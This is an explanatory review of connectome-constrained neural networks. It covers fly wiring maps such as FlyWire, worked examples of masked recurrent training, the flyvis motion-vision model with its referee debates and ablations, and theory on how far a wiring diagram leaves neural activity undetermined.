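# Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks: What Biological Wiring Diagrams Can and Cannot Show About Learning

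## Wiring diagrams, trained networks and structural assumptions

A connectome-constrained neural network is an artificial neural network that may use only the connections present in a measured connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in an animal's nervous system. Researchers build the map into the network and then train the parameters it does not specify. Some want a model of the animal, so that they can predict what a neuron does without recording from it. Others want to know whether wiring shaped by evolution makes a network better at learning. Most of this work uses the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose brain is small enough to map completely but still lets the fly walk, navigate, court and form memories.

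### What a connectome contains

To map a brain's wiring, researchers image it in very thin layers with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images and marks the synapses, the contacts where one neuron releases a chemical signal onto another. People then correct the tracing by hand, which took about 33 person-years for FlyWire, the map of an adult female fly's brain. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the finished map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses.

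The map gives the number of synapses between any two neurons in each direction, such as ten from the first onto the second and none in return. It also gives each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter, the chemical it releases, which software infers from the images. Modellers use this prediction to give each connection a plus or minus sign, since acetylcholine usually excites the receiving cell, while GABA and glutamate usually inhibit it. Dorkenwald and colleagues assume that each neuron releases only one transmitter, so all its outgoing connections have the same sign, though some fly neurons are known to release more than one.

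FlyWire's synapse counts are too low. Software found around 130 million synapses in the images, but the team could attach only 44.7% of their receiving ends to a corrected neuron. The software also makes false detections, so the FlyWire analyses include only connections with at least five synapses, which leaves about 2.7 million connections. A companion study of the fly's optic lobes, the brain regions behind the eyes, used a threshold of two. Which connections count as measured therefore depends partly on the threshold a modeller chooses.

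The male map is larger because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) counted 166,691 neurons and sorted them into 11,691 types. The team's journal version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. Published synapse totals for this map differ because they count different things. The software detected 312 million connections. Of these, 40.1% have both ends on a corrected neuron, giving the 125 million that Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone*. These synapses connect 25.6 million pairs of neurons, an average of just under five per pair, so FlyWire's five-synapse threshold would discard a large share of the pairs.

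### What it leaves out

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) explain in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the map specifies the paths by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do. Two connections with ten synapses each can differ in strength. In some fly neurons, an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.

A wiring diagram lacks several quantities that a modeller has to find elsewhere. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, lists how excitable each type of cell is, how strong a synapse is per contact, how fast a cell integrates its input (its time constant) and how fast its synapses change with experience. The diagram also lacks the rules by which synapses change and the gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that the FlyWire images are too coarse to show. It doesn't show neuromodulators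 either, which are chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse and alter how whole circuits respond. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, add glia, the non-neuronal cells that help regulate synapses, and point out that each map shows one animal at one moment. These gaps are usually called unmeasured physiology, and they matter because two circuits with identical wiring can behave differently.

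### From a map to a trainable network

Most connectome-constrained networks are recurrent, which means that activity can travel in loops. In the simplest version all neurons update together, step by step:

h(t+1) = σ(W h(t) + input)

Here h(t) is a list of each neuron's activity at step t. W is a square table of weights, in which the entry in row i and column j is how strongly neuron j drives neuron i. The function σ converts a neuron's summed input into its new activity. A common choice sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

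The connectome enters through a mask, a table M of ones and zeros with a one wherever the map has a connection. The network's weights are then W = M ⊙ W̃, where W̃ is a full table of trainable numbers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Take four neurons, with A connecting to B and C, B and C both connecting to D, and D connecting back to B:

| To ↓ From → | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
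| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the sixteen possible weights remain. They start at 0.5 for A→B, 1 for A→C, 1 for B→D, −0.2 for C→D (C is inhibitory) and 0.5 for D→B. All activities start at zero, and A receives a steady input of 1. After one step, A is at 1 and the others are still at zero. After two steps, B is at 0.5 and C is at 1. At step three, D receives 0.5 from B and −0.2 from C, so it rises to 0.3. At step four, feedback from D raises B to 0.65.

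Now suppose the task is for D to reach 0.8 at step three. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Here we can use half the squared error, which is (0.3 − 0.8)²/2 = 0.125. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. D's value at step three depends on B and C at step two, which depend on A at step one, so the calculation runs backwards through the steps and is called backpropagation through time. The slopes are −0.25 for B→D, −0.5 for C→D, −0.5 for A→B and +0.1 for A→C. The slope for D→B is zero because D has not yet been active. Subtracting a tenth of its slope from each weight raises D from 0.3 to about 0.42. Further rounds bring it closer to 0.8.

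Without the mask, training would also start to build a direct connection from A to D, because the slope for that connection is −0.5, as steep as any of the others. The mask multiplies that slope by zero, so the network has to solve the task through B and C.

The restriction is severe at the scale of a fly brain. A full weight table for FlyWire's neurons would have about 19 billion entries, but Pospisil and colleagues estimate that only around 0.01% of neuron pairs connect.

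### Structural inductive bias

The mask made one kind of solution easier for the four-neuron network to learn, before any training began. This is a structural inductive bias, an architecture's tendency to learn some solutions more easily than others because of how its parts connect, whatever data it is trained on.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, are a familiar example of building an assumption into a network's structure. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives only a small patch of the image, say three pixels by three, and every unit applies the same nine weights to its patch. On an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would have 100 million weights. It could represent the same function, because a convolution is a weight table with most entries at zero and the rest repeated, but it would have to learn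 what an edge looks like separately at every position. The convolutional design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an edge looks the same wherever it falls. This assumption suits photographs, so the network needs much less data to learn from them, but it would be a poor one if the pixels of every photograph were scrambled in the same way.

The fly's visual system has a similar layout, with much the same small circuit repeated behind each facet of the eye. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled that system with flyvis, a trainable network that repeats one local circuit exactly across a hexagonal grid. This makes flyvis a convolutional network as well as a model of the fly. If it learned faster than a network without this repetition, the repetition alone might be the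 reason.

A network's structure can affect what it can represent, how quickly training arrives at a good solution (counted in training steps or examples), and how well the trained network generalises to cases outside its training data. In the example above, structure limits what the network can represent, because D cannot respond to A before step three and activity in B never reaches A, whatever the weights. The three effects need separate tests, because a network can learn faster than another and end up no better, or match it in training and then do worse on new cases. Limits on representation probably matter least in large networks. Lappalainen and colleagues note that mathematical results on function approximation imply that networks with very different connections can perform the same task. A sparse network that runs for only a few steps may still hit such limits if the signal has no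 time to get from input to output.

### Four ways to build the network

To turn a wiring diagram into a working network, modelers must decide which numbers training may change. Lappalainen and colleagues let neurons of the same cell type share their properties. In their model, the weight between two neurons is the synapse count, times a sign, times a strength shared by every pair of neurons of those two types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are therefore always twice as strong as five, but a synapse between two other types may be stronger or weaker than one from Mi1 to T4. Training sets these shared strengths and each cell type's time constant and resting voltage, a total of 734 free parameters for a network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections.

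At the other extreme, every anatomical connection has its own trainable weight. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used this approach with the male map in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, training the network on addition and a small language task. Training is guaranteed to preserve only the topology, meaning which neurons connect to which. Synapse counts can supply the initial weights, but nothing keeps the weights near those values during training. A model that used every connected pair in the male map would have 25.6 million trainable weights.

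A third design freezes the weights at the signed synapse counts and trains the neurons instead, typically by giving each one an adjustable gain (how strongly it responds to input) and threshold. A model of the whole FlyWire brain would have 278,510 of these trainable parameters, two per neuron. Training can turn a cell's overall output up or down, but a cell that makes twenty synapses onto one partner and ten onto another keeps that two-to-one ratio.

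The last option is to fix everything inside the network and train only the readout, the final layer that turns activity into an answer. Such a fixed network is called a reservoir. If the readout is linear, training it is ordinary regression and doesn't require backpropagating errors through time. Researchers have also built reservoirs from maps of human brains, though those maps record links between regions rather than single neurons.

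The other three designs usually have a trained readout too, and a strong readout can solve a task while relying little on the wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues guarded against this by giving their readout only the network's activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so that comparison had to happen inside the fly network.

Training more of a network's parameters makes a good score easier to reach but harder to attribute to the measured wiring. With less training, the modeller has to guess more of the parameters, so a reservoir with fly wiring may fail because the guessed gains and time constants are wrong.

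### Simulation without training

Some models are not trained. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 FlyWire neurons as identical "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. Incoming signals push a unit's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards rest, and the unit fires when it crosses a threshold. A connection's strength is its synapse count, times its sign, times 0.275 millivolts, a constant that is the same across the brain and is the model's only free parameter. The team switched on the fly's sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, noted which other neurons fired, and checked many of the results in living flies.

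Of 164 testable predictions, 91% held. The figure drops to 84% without one large screen in which most cell types had no effect, which was easy to predict correctly. The connection weights clearly mattered. Sugar input activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with the weights randomly shuffled.

The model's wrong predictions point to physiology it omits. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not the simulated one. Phantom is probably inhibitory and may work by silencing another inhibitor. In the model, every neuron is silent until something drives it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model does not include.

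### Two questions that often merge

The simulation by Shiu and colleagues involves no learning. Its successes show that the wiring, with very little added, predicts a good deal of what a fly's brain does, but they provide no evidence about whether the same wiring would help a network learn.

Papers on trained networks often conflate whether the wiring predicts the animal's brain activity with whether it helps a network learn, but the two questions need different kinds of evidence. Researchers test the first by comparing the model's neurons with recordings from living flies. Testing the second requires training the same network on other wiring to see if it does worse. The other wiring is usually a null graph, which keeps chosen properties of the connectome and randomises the rest. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) states that large maps are a good reason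 to build such models but do not establish that real wiring outperforms a suitable null graph.

The two questions can have different answers. A network might match the fly neuron by neuron and still train more slowly than a random graph, since the wiring evolved under the constraints of a small head and a limited energy supply, with no pressure to be easy to train by gradient descent. And a fly network that learns addition well may do so because of some general feature of its graph, such as a few very highly connected neurons, in which case its success would reveal little about what those neurons do in a fly.

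## Predicting recorded neural activity from the fly's visual wiring

The fly's visual system is good for testing whether wiring predicts neural activity, because biologists have recorded from many of its cell types and know much of what it computes. Lappalainen and colleagues trained flyvis, their model of this system, to detect motion without using any neural recordings. They then checked whether the model's neurons responded to images as a fly's neurons do.

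### How a fly sees motion

A fruit fly's eye has 700 to 900 facets. Behind each facet is a column of cells that runs through the layers of the optic lobe (the lamina, medulla, lobula and lobula plate). Some cells, called ON cells, respond mainly when their patch of the scene gets brighter, and others, called OFF cells, when it gets darker. Signals from both kinds reach the T4 and T5 cells, which respond more to motion in one direction than in others. T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, labelled a to d, and each subtype responds most to a different direction.

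An earlier model from the same group, described in *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (Tschopp, Reiser and Turaga, 2018), had already recovered part of this. The team linked 43 cell types according to published partial maps and trained the network to track a moving object in eight video clips. Synapse counts set only the starting weights, and training could change the size of each weight but not its sign. All four T4 subtypes became direction selective. When the team started from random weights with the same signs, the network still learned to track objects, but its T4 cells did not acquire their known tuning. Small changes to the random starting weights changed which cells became direction selective.

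The T5 cells failed in both cases, probably because the map of their inputs was incomplete. The T4 result depended on both the wiring and a delay that Tschopp and colleagues added by hand to T4's inhibitory inputs, based on physiological data. Flyvis covers more of the circuit and learns its time constants in training.

### Building the network from partial maps

No complete map of the optic lobe was available when Lappalainen and colleagues built flyvis, so they merged two partial ones. One covered seven columns of the medulla, and the other supplied the inputs to T4 and T5. Together they contained 1,801 neurons. People had assigned about 830 of these to columns, and an algorithm placed the others using the positions of their synapses and the cells they connected to. Where both maps had a synapse count for a connection, the team kept the larger one. They dropped connections that averaged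 less than one synapse, and took the lamina's wiring from their earlier model.

The team corrected some of the wiring by hand. A cell can distinguish directions of motion only if different cell types contact it from different sides. The merged map lacked this known asymmetry in the inputs from Tm9 cells to T5, so the team replaced that connection with a smooth approximation based on published anatomy. The "measured" wiring in flyvis is therefore partly a reconstruction from the literature, especially in the T5 pathway.

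The team then copied the local circuit across a hexagonal grid of 721 columns. Most cell types appear once in every column, but two wide-ranging lamina types have only 123 cells each. In a real fly the columns differ, with synapse counts varying by roughly 10% between neighbours, according to the seven-column data the team cited to its referees.

### The equations and the 734 parameters

Each model neuron has a voltage V, which changes according to

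τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest + light + (sum of inputs from other neurons)

The light term is zero except in the photoreceptors. Without input, the voltage settles at V_rest. With steady input, it moves towards V_rest plus that input, and the time constant τ sets how quickly. During training, the simulation advances in 20-millisecond steps. A cell with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, the value at the start of training, covers 20/50 of the remaining distance at each step. If its resting voltage is 0.5 and it receives a steady input of 1, its voltage goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 1.14 on its way to 1.5. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, it would reach only 0.7 and then 0.86. These lags let the circuit compare present input with past input.

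The input that one neuron receives from another is

input = α × sign × N × f(V of the sending neuron)

The function f sets negative voltages to zero. N is the synapse count, which depends on the two cell types and on how far apart their columns are. The sign comes mainly from measurements of which transmitters and receptors each cell type's genes produce, though the team had to guess it for a few types. α is the trained strength that all connections between those two types share. Training can therefore scale the whole input from Mi9 cells to a T4 cell up or down, but the synapse counts fix how that input is divided among neighbouring columns.

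Training sets one value of α for each of the 604 connected pairs of cell types, and a time constant and a resting voltage for each of the 65 modelled types. That makes 734 parameters according to the published equations, although *How a tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI* (Lappalainen, 2024) gives 735. The scientific paper lists 64 cell types because biologists treat CT1, a single huge neuron that spans the optic lobe, as one type. Its endings in the medulla and the lobula act almost independently, so the team modelled them as two types. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026), which uses version 1.2.0 of the flyvis code, therefore lists 65.

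A fully connected recurrent network of about this size would have 2.2 billion parameters. Without any measured connections, using the same weights in every column cuts that to about 3 million, and limiting connections to a radius of five columns cuts it to about 385,000. The measured wiring reduces the number further, first by allowing only the 604 pairs of cell types that connect (about 55,000 parameters) and then by fixing the relative strengths within each pair.

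### Training on an animated film

The training task was to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction in which each part of an image moves. The team used 23 sequences from the computer-animated film *Sintel*, for which the true motion at every point is known. They converted 19-frame clips to greyscale, sampled them at 721 points and fed them to the photoreceptors. A readout then used the activity of 34 cell types at a single instant to estimate the direction and speed of image motion at each column.

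Gradient descent adjusted the fly network and the readout together to bring these arrows closer to the true ones. The readout had 7,427 parameters, ten times as many as the fly network. The team also penalized silent or runaway cells, so the wiring and the task were not the only constraints.

They trained 50 models because many different parameter settings might solve the task with the same wiring. According to the methods section, all 50 started from the same parameter values, but the researchers told a referee that the starting points were random. Either way, each model saw the clips in a different order and with different random flips, rotations and noise.

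### Comparison with recordings

To test the trained models, the team showed them the kinds of flashes and moving edges that biologists use in experiments. They compared the models' responses with recordings from 26 published studies, none of which had supplied training data.

Biologists know the ON or OFF preference of 32 of the modelled cell types. The median response across the ensemble matched all 32, and the single model with the lowest task error matched 30. Random guessing would match about 16. Models with the same wiring and signs but random values for the other parameters also predicted these preferences well, so training contributed little to this result.

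Direction selectivity is a harder test. The ensemble correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark ones, and that the cells feeding them have no preferred direction. The T5 predictions were less reliable. Only three of the four T5 subtypes responded more strongly to dark edges than to bright ones, and in many individual models T5 cells also responded to moving bright edges, which real T5 cells do not. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia et al., 2026) combined weights from two trained models into one with accurate direction selectivity in all eight T4 and T5 subtypes.

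The readout may partly explain the difference between T4 and T5. When Lappalainen and colleagues replaced each cell type's activity with its average, the task error rose most for T4. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee suggested that the network might learn T4's computation first and T5's only loosely, because the readout relied less on T5. In the final report, the referee still asked for an explanation of the difference.

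The model also reproduced part of the mechanism behind T4's selectivity. In the simulation, as in voltage recordings from flies, T4 receives fast excitation and slower inhibition from cells to one side. At the referees' request, the team silenced T4's inputs in the model and compared the results with published experiments. Silencing Mi1 abolished the T4 response, silencing Tm3 weakened it, and silencing Mi9 had no effect, all as in the fly. Silencing Mi4 preserved the response, as in the fly, but made it last longer than the fly's does. Agreement on mechanism is stronger evidence for the model than agreement on tuning alone, since a model can reproduce a cell's tuning through a different mechanism.

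The recordings did influence how the team presented its predictions. In the first version of the paper, a figure showed the responses of the single best-performing model, and a referee noticed that the responses of two lamina cell types, L1 and L2, were wrong. The team found that other models in the ensemble got them right, and switched the figure to an average over the group of models with the lowest task error. The average was more accurate, but the team chose it after seeing where the single model failed. The prediction that the cell type TmY3 detects motion independently of T4 and T5 is a cleaner test, because no motion recordings of TmY3 had been published at the time. The team told the referees that a colleague's unpublished recordings hinted at motion selectivity in TmY3, though the picture was more complex.

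### Opposite directions with nearly equal error

To see how far the 50 models agreed, the team grouped them by each cell type's responses to the film clips. The models fell into three groups for T4c, a subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies:

| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

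The correct group did best, but its error was only about 0.4% lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

The reversal came from two inhibitory cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, which contact T4c from different sides. In flies, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 is an OFF cell. A bright edge moving up excites the centre of T4c's field before it reaches the Mi4 cells above, so the inhibition arrives too late to stop the response. An edge moving down reaches those Mi4 cells first, and their slower inhibition coincides with the excitation at the centre. In the models that preferred the wrong direction, Mi4 and Mi9 had swapped their ON and OFF preferences, which reversed the direction T4c detected. The wiring diagram allows both arrangements, and training on the film did little to favour one over the other.

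A referee objected that the method still needs recordings to choose between models, and that these may be hard to obtain in less familiar circuits. The authors replied that only a few specific possibilities remained, and that measuring T4c alone would also settle the tuning of Mi4 and Mi9. They added that the correct group had ranked first by task error. Across the ensemble, models with lower error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity (a correlation of 0.60). Task error is therefore a useful guide, but it would be risky to rely on it for a cell that nobody has recorded when the margin is as small as it was for T4c. For TmY3, the models split into four groups, two of which had no preferred direction.

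The same referee objected to a sentence in the abstract that attributed the predictions to connectivity measurements alone. The revised sentence adds that the computation must also be known, but it still omits the signs, which came mainly from gene expression, and the sorting of neurons into cell types.

### Removing parts of the wiring

At the referees' request, Lappalainen and colleagues ran ablations, tests that remove one ingredient at a time. They trained further ensembles in which they withheld some of the measurements and let training set those values instead. The table separates direction selectivity (how strongly a cell favours some direction) from preferred direction (which one it favours). "Type-level connections" means that the model was given which cell types connect but not which individual cells do.

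| Fixed from measurements | Left to training | ON/OFF preference | Direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, counts, signs | Strengths and cell properties | Good | Good | Good |
| Connections, counts, signs | Readout only; other parameters random | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Connections, signs | Counts | Good | Good | Poor |
| Type-level connections, signs | Cell-level connections, counts | Good | Poor | Poor |
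| Connections, counts | Signs | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Connections | Counts, signs | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Type-level connections | Cell-level connections, counts, signs | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Connection signs and cell-type connectivity were enough for the model to recover ON and OFF preferences. Predicting direction selectivity required connections between individual cells and training on motion. Only the full model predicted preferred directions well, which is good evidence that the wiring and the task together constrain what individual neurons do.

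The ablations don't isolate the effect of the wiring, because withholding measurements also leaves the model less constrained. The variant in the last row has 11,593 free parameters, almost sixteen times as many as flyvis. Its predictions may be worse because it lacks the fly's particular connections, or because a less constrained model has more ways to solve the task. Separating these explanations would have required a model with equally tight constraints but the wrong connections.

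Cell-type labels are another important constraint. Treating the four T4 subtypes as one type and the four T5 subtypes as another did not make the predictions worse. When the team merged all the cells into three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions were no better than with random parameters. A referee had asked for this test because few other brain circuits have such a complete catalogue of cell types. The method may therefore be hard to transfer to a brain region where biologists have the wiring but cannot yet sort the neurons into types.

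The training task mattered just as much. When trained to reproduce its own visual input instead of estimating motion, the full network predicted neural tuning no better than a network with random parameters. Copying an image doesn't require comparing one moment with the next, so this training did little to make the circuit detect motion.

This result bears on a later model that learns without labels. Toyoda, Nishiura and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome-Constrained Unsupervised Learning Reveals Emergent Visual Representations in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, objected that a real fly never receives the correct optic flow as a teaching signal. They built a network from about 45,000 neurons and more than 4.5 million connections in FlyWire's map of the right optic lobe, and trained the connection weights so that the network reproduced the signals of its own photoreceptors. They also shifted the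 target slightly in time, so that matching it depended partly on learning how scenes change.

The network reproduced its input accurately, and cells in deeper layers were moderately active. But Toyoda and colleagues did not compare individual cells with recordings or train the same network with rewired connections. Accurate reconstruction shows that visual information can travel through the wiring and back, but the cells along the way might still behave quite unlike a fly's. The failed control in flyvis is a reason to suspect this, although the two networks differ too much for it to be conclusive.

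### Why sparse wiring may help

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because each fly neuron connects to few others. A sparse map leaves fewer connection strengths to estimate, and perhaps fewer ways to solve the task. They tested this on artificial networks, where they knew every parameter. They trained networks with six hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, removing weak connections until only a chosen percentage remained. For each of these networks, they then trained a second one on the same digits. The second network was given the first one's connections and their signs, as if from a brain map, but had to learn the strengths and resting voltages from scratch.

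The responses of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when the original network had 10% of its possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80%. If the second network was also given rough estimates of the connection strengths, each off by up to half, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. Flyvis falls between these cases, since it is given relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not across pairs.

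A referee doubted both parts of the experiment. The version with strength estimates penalised the second network for departing from them, so its success was nearly guaranteed. In the other version, the referee argued, neurons in a dense network have no clear identity. Two networks might use the same method with different neurons in each role, and comparing matching neurons would miss the similarity. The authors replied that biologists can also identify neurons by shape and gene expression, and they dropped the data point for fully connected networks.

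The referee's argument weakens the claim that dense networks find different mechanisms. But predictions of what a particular neuron does still fail, whether the mechanism changed or only moved to another cell. The simulation also used networks without loops on a task that didn't involve time, so it only indirectly supports a recurrent model of motion vision. Theoretical work has since examined why one wiring diagram can support many solutions.

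### The missing comparison

None of these tests compares the fly's wiring with another fixed wiring. A referee asked for a comparison with an artificial network that had the same sparseness and general connection statistics as the fly's and was trained on the same task (a null graph). The authors responded with the ablations, in which training could choose the missing connections. They concluded that the full wiring gives the network a good structural starting point for the task, but without a null graph, the tests cannot show whether it is a better starting point than other sparse patterns.

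The available figures on task error show no advantage for the fly's wiring. The variant that was given only which cell types connect had slightly lower error than flyvis. An ordinary convolutional network with about 415,000 parameters did much better, although it received only two frames at a time. The paper attributes both results to the larger number of parameters in these models.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues later compared flyvis with a network that had the same number of connections. They took a trained network built using only which cell types connect, let its weights vary separately, and pruned it to flyvis's 1.51 million connections. After further training, its error on unseen clips was 2% lower than flyvis's. On a separate task, judging whether an approaching object would hit the observer, it was also more robust than flyvis to almost all the image disturbances they tried. The comparison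 still doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring, because the pruned network had far more trainable weights and training had chosen which connections to keep. *FlyHack* (2026), a later stress test of flyvis, raises a similar problem with comparisons to convolutional networks, which also differ from flyvis in recurrence, parameter sharing and training schedule.

Flyvis is therefore good evidence that measured wiring, together with cell types, signs and a suitable task, can predict much of what individual neurons do. It provides no evidence that a network with the fly's wiring learns faster or ends up better at the task than one wired differently, which Lappalainen and colleagues were not trying to show. They told the referees that they used optic flow to constrain the unknown parameters, and that they cared less about the model's accuracy on the task than about its predictions of neural activity.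 Other groups have since trained rewired versions of flyvis to test directly how the wiring affects learning.

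## What a wiring diagram leaves undetermined: theory

The 50 trained versions of flyvis had the same wiring and nearly the same task error, but in some of them T4c cells preferred the wrong direction of motion. Modellers call this degeneracy, meaning that different parameter settings produce the same function. The problem predates whole-brain maps. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) noted that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available connectivity data.

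Whether two networks have "the same function" depends on what the modeller compares. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* separates three levels: a network's outputs, the activity of its neurons over time, and its connection weights. Networks can agree at one level and differ at another. A task fixes the outputs and a connectome fixes much of the information about the weights, but neuroscientists mostly want to know about the activity.

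### A teacher and a student with the same connections

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of simulated networks to find out how much the wiring determines. In each pair, a "teacher" network represents the animal's brain, and a "student" network represents a modeller's attempt to reproduce it. Because the teacher is simulated, the researchers know what every one of its neurons does and can check the student against it.

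A common way to write such a network is

τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j W_ij r_j + u_i

r_i = φ(g_i (x_i − b_i))

Here x_i is the input that neuron i has accumulated, r_i is its activity, u_i is any signal from outside the network, and W_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j. The gain g_i sets how strongly the neuron responds, and the bias b_i works as a threshold. The student has the teacher's W but not its gains and biases. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the map would supply up to a million entries of W and leave 1,000 gains and 1,000 biases unknown.

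Training on the task alone often fails to recover the teacher. In a talk on the theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that knowing a network's connections and task is often not enough to determine how its activity unfolds. Training on recordings worked much better. A student trained to match the activity of a small number of the teacher's neurons also predicted the activity of the others well above chance. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied the method to several teachers, including two built from fly connectomes: the circuit that drives a larva's motor neurons, and the adult's head-direction system, which tracks the direction the fly is facing.

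These conditions are favourable because the student has a perfect map and uses the same equations as the teacher. Real brains don't follow the modeller's equations, and maps of them miss synapses.

### Two neurons, one output

A chain of two neurons is enough to show the ambiguity. An input u drives neuron 1, neuron 1 drives neuron 2, and the activity of neuron 2 is the output. Both connections have a strength of 1, and both biases are zero. If the neurons have gains g₁ and g₂, their activities settle at g₁u and g₁g₂u, so the output depends on the gains only through their product.

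| | g₁ | g₂ | Neuron 1 when u = 1 | Output when u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Student | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

These networks produce the same output for every positive input, so no amount of training on the output could distinguish them, even though neuron 1 is four times as active in the teacher.

Biases can also change which inputs a neuron responds to. Suppose all the gains are 1, and the teacher has a bias of 1 on neuron 1 while the student has a bias of 1 on neuron 2. Both networks output 0 until the input u exceeds 1, and then output u − 1. But at an input of 0.5, neuron 1 is silent in the teacher and active in the student. A biologist recording neuron 1 would call it selective for strong inputs in the teacher but not in the student.

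Recording neuron 1 resolves the ambiguity in both examples, but recording neuron 2 adds nothing, because its activity is the output that the student already matches. The choice of neurons to record can therefore matter as much as their number. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar use their theory to estimate which neurons an experimenter should record first to improve predictions of the rest.

### Stiff and soft directions

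The ambiguity also appears in the shape of the loss. For the chain with an input of 1, half the squared error is (g₁g₂ − 1)²/2. Raising both gains by 1% from the teacher's values changes the output by about 2%, while raising one and lowering the other by 1% leaves it almost unchanged. A combination of parameter changes that raises the loss steeply is called a stiff direction, and one that barely raises it is called a soft direction.

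At the teacher's gains, the curvature of the loss is 4.25 in the stiffest direction and zero in the softest. Suppose the experimenter records neuron 1, and training also penalises half the squared error in its activity. The lowest curvature then rises from zero to about 0.9, so there is no longer a soft direction along which the student can drift.

Liu notes that circuit models tend to have a few stiff directions and many soft ones, and uses the curvature in each direction to work out how training behaves near a solution. If the curvature in some direction is λ and the learning rate is η, each training step multiplies the remaining parameter error in that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η at 0.1, fifty steps remove over 99% of the error where λ is 1, but only about 5% where λ is 0.01. A trained model's parameters therefore stay close to their starting values along soft directions, and may reflect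 those values more than the wiring or the task.

Some soft directions do not affect predictions of individual neurons. *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes one in large random networks, where making connections stronger and neurons proportionally less sensitive leaves every firing rate unchanged. A modeller could never recover the true parameters from those rates, but could still predict every neuron's activity. Soft directions cause trouble when they leave the task score unchanged but alter what individual neurons do, as in the two-neuron chain.

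### How many neurons to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the minimum number of neurons that need to be recorded depends on the dimension of the network's activity, not on the number of neurons in the network. The dimension is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the activity of all the neurons. If 1,000 neurons only ever produce mixtures of five patterns, the dimension is about five.

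A rough counting argument makes this plausible. Suppose the student's errors are also mixtures of a small number of patterns, D, each present in an unknown amount. If the student gets a recorded neuron exactly right, the patterns must cancel out at that neuron, which gives one equation for the amounts. D such equations are normally enough to force all D amounts to be zero, so the errors vanish in the unrecorded neurons too, however many there are.

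The argument relies on the errors being simple. This is more plausible when the connections are fixed, because a wrong gain can then affect other neurons only along paths in the map. The argument also suggests that richer activity requires more recordings, but a bigger brain alone does not. A set of recorded neurons that is sufficient while a fly walks in the dark may be too small when the fly courts in daylight.

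### When the connections are unknown

Without the connectome, the student network in Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's study failed to infer the activity of unrecorded neurons. They describe the difference between the solutions with and without the connectome as qualitative, so the extra parameters to fit don't fully explain it.

One reason is that unrecorded neurons in an unconstrained network have no fixed identity. If a student fits the recordings perfectly, two of its unrecorded neurons can be swapped, along with all their connections, gains and biases, without changing the activity of the recorded neurons. Each swapped neuron then has the activity the other had. With 100 unrecorded neurons there are about 10¹⁵⁸ such arrangements, and all of them fit the recordings equally well. A fixed connectome rules out nearly all of these swaps, because two neurons rarely have identical connections.

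An unknown connection can also affect recordings in much the same way as an unknown property of a cell. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* examines a small circuit with two recorded neurons and a hidden neuron whose recent firing affects its own activity. Replacing that self-effect with a hidden inhibitory pathway of suitable strength left the apparent influence of one recorded neuron on the other much the same, so someone with only those two recordings could not tell a property of one cell from the effect of another.

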